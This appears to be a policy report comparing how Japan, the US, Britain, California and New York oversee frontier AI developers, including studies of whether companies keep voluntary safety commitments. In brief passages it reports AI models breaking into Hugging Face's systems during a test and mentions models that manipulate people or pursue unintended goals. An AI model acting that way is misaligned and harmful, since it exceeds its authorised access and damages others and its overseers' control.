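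Even the legal basis for the investigation might be weak. Article 16 refers to cases in which someone's rights "are infringed". At the working group's first meeting, a member questioned whether officials could ask for a report when they only feared an infringement, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). For a model that could cause a catastrophe, a report would be most useful before any infringement.

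Other Japanese laws have penalties, but they cover different problems. The privacy regulator can demand reports, inspect companies and issue orders. In 2020 the Diet raised the maximum fine for a company that defies an order to ¥100 million. The regulator warned OpenAI in June 2023 about collecting sensitive personal data without consent. Consumer law could apply if a developer advertised safeguards that did not exist. The Product Liability Act covers physical goods, so it could apply to a robot with faulty software but generally not to a model that people use online. A developer that handles personal data lawfully and advertises honestly could still release a model with dangerous hacking capabilities. Another member of the working group made a similar point about laws for particular industries, which mostly govern the use of AI rather than its development and testing.

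### Japan's proposal to add penalties

The working group held its first meeting in October 2026, and by the end of November a government AI strategy panel had outlined a bill. The government still has to finalize the bill and submit it to the Diet, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), a Jiji Press news report.

The group began by separating very capable AI systems from all others, and a few specified dangers from all other risks. The specified dangers are misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behaviour by AI that seriously disrupts society. The group saw a strong case for binding rules only where a very capable system poses one of these dangers. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to deal with the rest.

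Under the November 18 outline, providers of such systems would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could demand further reports, recommend improvements and then order them. A provider would face a penalty for ignoring a demand for a report or an order to improve, but not simply for having poor safeguards. This suits a technology for which nobody can yet write a complete list of good safeguards. It also means officials have to notice a problem before they can enforce anything, which depends on the reports and on the staff who read them.

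The outline left out the size of the penalties and the level of capability that would trigger the duties. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports that the later draft includes on-site inspections, fines of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey orders, and up to a year in prison for individuals. That fine is small for a leading AI company. The working group's comparison with other jurisdictions lists maximum fines of €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide sales for breaches of the EU's rules on general-purpose models, and $1 million under California's law and similar state laws. Inspections and the risk of prison would probably worry executives more than the fine. The maximum fine under South Korea's AI law is even lower, at about $21,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

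The bill would cover foreign services with a certain level of use in Japan. Some members of the working group worried that domestic companies would bear most of the burden if Japan could not enforce the rules abroad. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, raised the same objection when the group consulted six companies. Other members worried about models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download, because there may be no identifiable developer to receive an order.

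Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary told the group that voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient", and supported government oversight limited to the most advanced developers. It suggested legal duties to report serious incidents and to produce a risk report every six months. Google warned against rigid rules and opposed any duty before a model's release. It wanted incident reports only for cases such as those in which serious harm had happened in Japan. Google's proposal would spare developers many reports about harmless events, but it would give officials less warning of a disaster.

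### The US federal approach

The federal government relies on three voluntary arrangements, and the oldest is general advice. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 after Congress told it to write a voluntary one. The framework has four functions. An organization governs its use of AI by deciding who is responsible, maps where a system will operate and whom it could hurt, measures the risks, and manages them. A hospital that wanted software to read X-rays might put a senior doctor in charge, look at which patients the software would affect, test its error rate on each group, and keep a radiologist involved where the software did badly.

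The framework leaves each organization to decide how much risk is acceptable, so a developer could carry out all four functions carefully and still release a model that others would consider too dangerous. NIST does not inspect anyone's work. As with its cybersecurity framework, the incentive to follow the framework comes from elsewhere. For instance, an AI law that Texas passed in 2025 gives a company a defence against state enforcement if it substantially follows NIST's companion guidance on generative AI and finds the violation through internal review.

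CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, works more directly with developers. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 several large technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed to give the federal government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. CAISI has no statutory power to make a developer sign an agreement or to stop a release after a bad test result.

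The newest arrangement is Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Officials must develop a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". This definition is narrower than the usual legal definition of a frontier model, which is based on computing power. A model that was excellent at biology but poor at hacking would not qualify, even if it was dangerous.

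Officials must also design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive the model. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The aim is to let organizations such as power companies and banks find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use the same model against them. The order does not provide for the government to approve or reject the model after the 30 days.

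An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day window. Trump abandoned it in May and signed the 30-day version in June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Thirty days is a short time to test a model, tell the owners of vulnerable systems and get the repairs made. But a 90-day delay would give a developer in close competition a strong reason to stay out of a scheme it can legally ignore.

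The agencies had until August 1, 2026, to produce the benchmark and the framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Outsiders cannot easily judge what the scheme has achieved since then, because the benchmark is secret and the order does not require officials to publish which models qualify, which developers take part or what the tests find.

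### If a developer refuses in the United States

Section 3 of the order, which sets up the testing scheme, imposes no consequence on a developer that declines to take part or ignores a warning. It also says that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause only prevents officials from using the section to justify licensing. Congress could still create a license by statute, and another part of the order preserves whatever powers agencies already have.

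Those powers are patchy. If a developer refused to provide a model that anyone can download, the government could download and test it anyway. CAISI evaluated downloaded models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025. The government could also stop using a model that did badly in tests. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove software made by Kaspersky, a Russian security company, from their systems. Such a directive binds federal agencies but not the supplier's other customers.

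The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, could take action against a developer that misled the public about its safeguards or treated consumers unfairly. It can also require companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children and teenagers who use chatbots as companions. It could use similar orders to obtain some of the documents a developer had withheld from CAISI. But the orders would have to relate to consumer protection or competition, and the agency could not use the answers to approve or forbid a release.

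A president might also look for authority in older national security laws. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute about industrial supplies, to require developers of very large models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A future president could try something similar, though a company could reasonably argue in court that Congress did not write the statute to supervise AI safety.

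Criminal law would be of little use against a developer that declines a safety test. Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and declining a test is not that crime. Product liability and negligence suits could follow if someone is hurt, but they would not give the government access to the model beforehand.

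### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, tests advanced models and studies how they could cause serious harm. It has no statutory right to see a model. Developers give it access by agreement, in some cases before release. It can tell them what it finds but cannot make them act on it.

A developer that refused would still be subject to Britain's other regulators. The data protection regulator can demand information and impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The competition authority can fine companies for misleading consumers. These powers matter only when the danger involves personal data or false advertising.

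The Grok case shows how much difference an applicable law can make. In January 2026, while Japan was waiting for X to answer its request, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom can demand information and fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. But the Act is about harmful content on online services, so it would not help much with a model that could assist an attack on a water company.

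In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's position in November was that countries should first agree on principles for keeping AI under human control, and that a British bill could come later. If reaching that agreement takes a long time, Britain will continue to depend on developers' consent for access to their most dangerous models.

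### Can reputation and good relations replace penalties?

Defenders of these policies expect companies to comply out of self-interest. The Future of Privacy Forum argues that Japanese businesses value their reputations so highly that public exposure could be a powerful deterrent. Clifford Chance adds that following the guidelines should count in directors' favour if an AI accident leads to a dispute over whether they did their job. The firm also thinks a company may prefer not to risk the government using its undefined power to take "other necessary measures".

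Good relations with officials can be valuable too. The NSA knows things about foreign hackers that a developer cannot learn by itself, and under Executive Order 14409 officials are to share their assessments with developers as appropriate. The government is also an important customer. Developers that take part help choose which companies get early access to a powerful new model, which could be worth a lot commercially. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that analysed the order, expects that companies outside the scheme may face informal pressure, especially once their competitors join.

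These incentives are real, and the agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft show that major developers will grant access without a legal duty. The agreements don't show whether companies keep their broader safety promises, and they give little indication of what a developer would do if a test produced a bad result just before an important release. A developer can help the government repair weak software at little expense, and may please its customers by doing so, but it could lose a large part of its business if it withdrew a model.

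Reputational damage also works as a sanction only if people find out what a developer did. Developers have good reasons to want confidentiality before they hand over an unreleased model, including protecting trade secrets and not revealing how to misuse the model, so Executive Order 14409 provides for nondisclosure terms. Customers and investors may then never learn that a developer refused a test or ignored its result. Japan's government had more freedom to publish, yet the working group's outline did not name the uncooperative businesses. Officials could reduce the conflict between confidentiality and publicity by publishing whether each developer took part and whether it dealt with the main findings, but not the technical details.

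Informal pressure can also be unfair to the company. Officials may quietly leave a business out of meetings or contracts without giving it an explanation or a hearing, whereas a business facing a fine normally learns what it has done wrong and can appeal. Ropes & Gray points out that under the American scheme, a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets the secret criteria, and the public has no opportunity to comment on them. The firm adds that foreign developers may be reluctant to submit a model to a US intelligence agency.

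The Japanese proposal suggests that officials there do not think soft law has failed in general. The working group rejected rules on AI development and use as such, and wanted to keep guidelines for most systems and most risks. A company choosing a chatbot for its website, for example, may need only good advice. The group argued for penalties only in the case of a small number of very capable systems, where one company's refusal to share information could leave the government unprepared for an attack.

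## Do AI companies keep safety promises that nobody can enforce?

AI companies keep many of their voluntary safety promises, but rarely all of them, and several leading developers have since weakened the most demanding ones. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found public evidence that the average company had done about half of what it promised in 2023. It is harder to say whether penalties would have helped, because the available studies mostly measure what companies publish, and none compares these companies with similar ones under binding rules.

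### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. These included red-teaming their models (attacking them deliberately to find weaknesses), sharing information about risks, and protecting unreleased model weights from theft. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House did not set up a system to monitor whether they did.

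Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point only if its public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and anything published after December 31, 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent and settled the rest with their co-authors.

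The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The July 2023 group averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to produce evidence, so the researchers suspect that the promises fitted the July group's business better.

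Results for individual promises varied even more:

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share safety information with government | 2 |
| Red-team for all the listed risks | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety team | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

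Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero. Some may have had good security and chosen not to describe it to potential thieves, but at least one company met each of the three indicators for this commitment, so some disclosure is evidently possible. The next lowest average was 34 percent, for the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws. Secrecy is a weaker excuse there, because a reward scheme works only if people know about it.

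The highest average score, 92 percent, was for marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognize them. This average is misleading, because half the companies made no models that generate audio or images, and most of those companies automatically got full scores. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 percent.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the next set of promises, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which had a deadline. Others joined later, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twenty signatories. The companies agreed to assess their models' risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain what they would do if a model crossed one. They also promised "not to develop or deploy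 a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold.

Each company was to publish a safety framework setting this out by the Paris summit of February 10–11, 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). This promise is a useful test because anyone can check whether a document exists by a given date. Soon after the deadline, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included policies from twelve companies. xAI's was still a draft.

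Eight of the twenty signatories had published no framework by late 2025, including all three Chinese companies and Mistral, France's leading AI developer. Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name Zhipu, still had none in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline.

The published frameworks often commit companies to little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, deliberately chose a demanding standard for a young industry, so Anthropic's score does not mean that it neglected two-thirds of its duties.

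A framework that combined the best of AI companies' existing promises on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. For example, Anthropic describes in detail an executive responsible for carrying out its policy, while eight of the twelve companies mention nobody comparable. Seven give internal auditors no role, and none promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

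Companies do not always follow the frameworks they publish. xAI had promised to share evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's abilities, tests and limits. Grok 4 also scored above the capability thresholds for hacking in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published in August, left those thresholds out. Stelling and colleagues don't establish why xAI removed them, but without them outsiders could no longer say that Grok 4 had exceeded a threshold in the company's current policy.

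Outsiders could catch these cases because they could see that the document was missing and the thresholds had been deleted. For promises about internal conduct, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. By then, only Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, had made notable commitments to have outsiders check.

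### Two indexes that track the companies

The White House study was a single measurement. Two other projects repeat their measurements, which makes it possible to look for trends, although both have changed their criteria over time.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much a developer tells the public about its main model. It awards up to 100 points for disclosures about the resources used to build the model, the model itself, and its use after release. It does not measure whether the model is safe, so a developer could earn points by clearly reporting bad test results.

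*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies revealed least about their training data, the computing power they used, who uses their models, and the models' effects on society.

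Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original indicators, and it also added companies. The researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, whereas every company submitted a report in 2024. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score much higher. Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

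The second project is broader and more subjective. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and harms that have already occurred. They used public documents and a company survey, with evidence up to June 3, 2026. Each expert could decide how much each of the 37 indicators mattered.

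Anthropic came first again, with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades were lowest for preparing to control future AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, and no company got more than a D+ in that category.

The table compares five developers across the four assessments. The first two score columns are percentages of different things, so a drop between them does not mean that a company got worse.

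| Company | White House promises, evidence to end of 2024 | Quality of safety framework, 2025 | Change in Transparency Index, 2024 to 2025 | AI Safety Index, winter 2025 to summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | −5 points | C+ to C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | −14 points | C+ to C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | −6 points | C to C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | −29 points | D to D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | First scored in 2025 | D to F |

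The changes in the last column also need careful interpretation. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming 2025) announced the previous edition in December 2025, and that edition covered eight companies. The 2026 edition added indicators on serious incidents and military use. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey, so its graders had less information than before, though they also criticized the company for the mass production of sexual images of children with Grok.

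The Future of Life Institute is also an advocacy organization, and companies' scores on its index depend partly on agreeing with it. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence, and another is whether it filled in the institute's survey. These are two of 37 indicators and probably don't explain the large gaps between companies, but they are a reason not to read the overall grade as a measure of kept promises.

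### How companies have rewritten their own policies

A company that cannot or does not want to keep a voluntary promise can change it. According to the 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came too close to their danger thresholds.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, whatever its competitors did. Version 3, released in February 2026, replaced this with what the index describes as "consideration" of a pause, depending on competitors. Anthropic's stated reason was that the world may not be any safer if one careful developer stops while less careful ones continue.

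Suppose a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and adequate safeguards would take another four months. Anthropic's earlier policy would have required it to wait, but under the new one it could consider whether competitors were about to release something similar, and might decide not to pause.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a single company, since a pause may achieve little if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model the following week. But the argument becomes self-defeating when all the leading developers adopt it, because each can then cite the others as a reason not to pause. OpenAI's revised framework also leaves room to adjust its safeguards in response to competitors. According to the index's reviewers, Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has retreated from its own.

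The new policies are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which all four companies signed. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the threshold, and the promise has no exception for what competitors do. Nobody has the authority to decide whether a revised policy breaks that promise.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three said this would require well-funded developers in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify, and no company offered to go first. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the changes as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments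 had built a durable replacement.

Companies have also added safeguards, sometimes in the same documents:

- Anthropic's policy now provides for outside reviews of its risk reports and of whether it has followed its own procedures.
- Google DeepMind extended its framework to models that manipulate people, models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and the use of unreleased models inside the company.
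- Meta published more detail about how it identifies risks and how a disaster might unfold. It also added provisions on losing control of a model.
- OpenAI broadened its risk testing enough to take first place in that part of the index.

Most of these additions require a company to examine or explain more, whereas the pledges that companies weakened would have required them to stop. A count of pages or topics could therefore show that safety policies improved between 2024 and 2026, even though their limits on development became less firm.

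When a company revises its safety policy, outsiders often cannot tell whether it is making a sensible update or weakening its promises. A policy written in 2023 may well have contained tests that proved useless, and revising it would then be good practice. But Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments appear to have weakened over time without clear justification. They suggest that a log of changes, with reasons, would help readers judge each revision.

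### Why companies break or weaken promises

Researchers usually give three reasons why AI companies break safety promises: the promises are vague, nobody verifies them, and companies that keep them are at a competitive disadvantage. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

Vague wording makes compliance hard to judge. The White House asked companies to commit "generally" to protecting children. Meta received the point for this commitment because it works with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Under many safety frameworks, a company "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", so almost any decision would be consistent with them.

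But vagueness does not explain the clearest failures. The Seoul signatories had an exact deadline for publishing a framework, and eight of them missed it. A promise to run a program that detects insider threats is fairly specific, yet only one company showed that it had one. Vague promises may even raise a company's score, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard.

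The evidence on verification is weaker. None of the White House signatories faced an official check, so the study cannot show how much better they would have done with one. The Seoul deadline suggests that visibility alone does not make companies keep their promises, since anyone could see which companies had missed it. A verifier might matter more for conduct inside a company, such as whether staff completed a test before a release.

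Competition is the explanation with the most direct evidence, because companies have written it into their policies. It explains well why they weakened their pledges to pause, since keeping those pledges could lose them much of their market. It does not explain why Mistral published no framework, since writing one takes little work and its competitors already had. A company may also blame competition for a decision it made for other reasons.

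Companies' own priorities and resources also seem to affect how well they keep their promises. No company faced penalties, yet scores on the White House commitments ranged from 13 to 83 percent. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74 percent, and the other signatories averaged 41 percent. The Forum's technical guidance on voluntary commitments may have helped its members, but they are also some of the richest developers and could more easily afford safety staff. Wan and colleagues concluded that transparency depends mainly on how much each company cares about it.

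These explanations also suggest how to improve voluntary agreements. Wang and colleagues recommend promises that specify what counts as keeping them, apply to the right kind of company, and require public evidence, for instance in a report after six months. The government's latest agreement only partly follows this advice.

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. It calls for internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, independent audits, and a board-level committee to review progress, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

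In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the agreement as a step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* considers the safeguards sensible but objects that the text relies on "believe" and "should", and expects no company to slow down while companies gain more from racing ahead than from avoiding safety failures. The independent audits could be the most important part, because they would provide the verifier that the agreement lacks, but that depends on who chooses the auditors and whether the auditors can publish their findings.

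The government has been less open about its voluntary scheme for testing models before release. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House had no plans to publish even the scheme's framework. Researchers therefore cannot score companies against it.

### Would penalties have made a difference?

These studies show that companies often do not demonstrate that they have kept their promises, and can revise a burdensome promise without legal consequences. The studies do not show how much of this behavior results from the lack of enforcement.

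Disclosure is a poor measure of safety. In the White House study, a company scores zero when the researchers find no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent security that says nothing gets the same score as one with no security. The Future of Life Institute also has to assume that official company reports are true. Its staff cannot see, for example, how much a developer spends on protecting its model weights.

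The White House study could also overrate a company. OpenAI had the highest score. Duball recounts a September 2026 *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had overlooked staff warnings about security months before an incident in which the company's AI hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The study's evidence ended in 2024, so the *Times* report does not contradict it. But a company can publish a lot about safety and still make a bad decision under time pressure, and a study of documents would probably miss this.

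The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. To measure the effect of enforcement, a researcher would want two groups of similar companies with the same duties, only one of which could be fined. No such groups exist among frontier developers. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI score slightly higher on the Transparency Index than those that did not, but they chose to sign, so they may have been more open to begin with. The code also mixes guidance with enforcement, because companies can use it to show compliance with a binding law.

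The studies also don't show that voluntary promises are useless. Wang and colleagues did not measure what companies were doing before they signed. Some companies may have tested their models and reported the results anyway, so the commitments would deserve little credit for a high score. Others may have started because of the commitments, and for them a score of 50 percent would be an improvement. The researchers want future agreements to require reports, partly to find out whether commitments change what companies do.

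Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU, according to the 2026 index. This timing hints that law has an effect, but the companies' models were also becoming much more capable during those months, which could have prompted the revisions without any law. The pause pledges became weaker over the same period. A company that expects a regulator to hold it to its own plan has reason to write a more complete plan and to promise less in it.

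Voluntary promises can matter even where companies break them, because legislators borrow from them. The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul became a legal requirement for large developers under California's SB 53, and signatories of the EU's code must give one to the European regulator. By the time legislators acted, they had a dozen examples showing that companies could produce such documents. A study that counts only kept and broken promises misses this influence. It will also be harder to compare the effects of voluntary promises and legal duties in future, since many of the same companies now have both covering the same conduct.

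## What changes when a company's own safety plan becomes legally binding?

California can sue a large AI developer for breaking its own safety plan, although the developer decides most of what the plan contains. New York will be able to do the same from January 1, 2027. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. California officials concluded that the state's new law did not require a report of the incident, and the Attorney General later sued OpenAI under older laws.

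### How SB 53 works

California's law, SB 53, asks most of the largest companies. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have to publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading anyone about catastrophic risk. A large one has six main duties:

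1. It writes and publishes a frontier AI framework covering ten subjects. These include how it decides that a model could be dangerous, what it does in response, how it protects model weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use.
2. It follows that framework and reviews it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.
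3. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
4. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
5. It reports a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
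6. It makes no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

The main change from the voluntary system is that a company now has a legal duty to follow its framework. No one had the authority to rule that a company had broken its Seoul commitments. A California court can now rule that a company has broken its framework and impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the Attorney General can bring the case. The Act does not explain how to count violations, so a company that skipped the same promised test on three models might owe one penalty or three. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

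### How New York's law differs

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after the legislature agreed to amend it. She had objected that the bill imposed broad duties that weren't specific enough, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

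The amendments, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, brought the Act much closer to SB 53. The two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and share a definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The main remaining difference for a developer in an emergency is the deadline for reporting an incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, gives it as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. The new penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *What the RAISE Act Does*, from the technology site AlgeriaTech.

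| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 computing operations | The same |
| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | More than $500 million a year | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
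| Enforcing body | Attorney General | Attorney General and the Department of Financial Services, though accounts of their roles differ |
| Special protection for staff who report dangers | Yes, for staff who work on serious risks | None |

PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026), published before the amendments, reported that the Attorney General would enforce the Act and a new office in the Department of Financial Services would oversee it. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the amended Act as giving the department broad enforcement authority too. Either way, New York will have an office with a general power to write rules under the Act, which California lacks. The office may adopt regulations to implement the law "as needed", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. It could settle details such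 as the form of an incident report. Companies would probably fight an attempt to use the power to set minimum safety standards, since the legislature chose to let them write their own frameworks.

### Who can safely report a problem

Many breaches of a safety plan would be visible only to employees, so whistleblower protections matter a lot. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

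The weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. If an engineer who works on a model's speed notices that colleagues have faked a safety test, California's general whistleblower law still protects the engineer for reporting a breach of SB 53. But that law may not help if the engineer finds something dangerous that breaks no law, such as a reckless practice that the company's framework allows.

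New York's Act has no whistleblower protections. The Washington think tank CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, including New York's, in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found such protections in most of the others.

### A weak plan is easier to obey

A law that enforces a company's own plan is only as demanding as the plan. Suppose two developers have models that are good at breaking into computer networks. Under Developer A's framework, senior staff must discuss the danger before a release and take whatever measures they consider appropriate. They talk for an hour, decide no measures are necessary, and release the model. Developer B has promised three weeks of attacks by outside specialists. It stops the attacks after two weeks because a competitor is about to launch, and releases its model with most of the flaws repaired.

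Developer B has probably made the safer product, but it has broken SB 53 and could owe $1 million. Developer A has probably complied, if its framework covers the ten subjects and it describes its assessment honestly. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks.

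This gives a company's lawyers a reason to change "will" to "may" throughout the framework. The text also appears to let Developer B avoid a breach by formally cutting the testing period to two weeks, releasing the model the same day, and publishing the change and its reasons up to 30 days later.

One of several replies from supporters of the law is that publication allows comparison. Every large developer has to address the same ten subjects, so researchers and customers can compare the frameworks directly, and a company that deletes a safeguard has to give a reason. That is an improvement on the voluntary system, under which Stelling and colleagues often could not find any reason for a change. But companies with poor frameworks received poor public scores before these laws came into force, and many seem not to have been bothered by them.

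Another possible answer is to require more in every framework. The ten subjects set the minimum topics a framework must cover, but they don't require particular safeguards. For example, a developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but it doesn't have to use any. According to CSIS, California's legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and New York's legislators dropped a similar duty. Illinois has since made audits mandatory by law. California's government now wants to go further too, and in November 2026 it recommended that the state set baseline standards instead of the companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). That change would need legislation.

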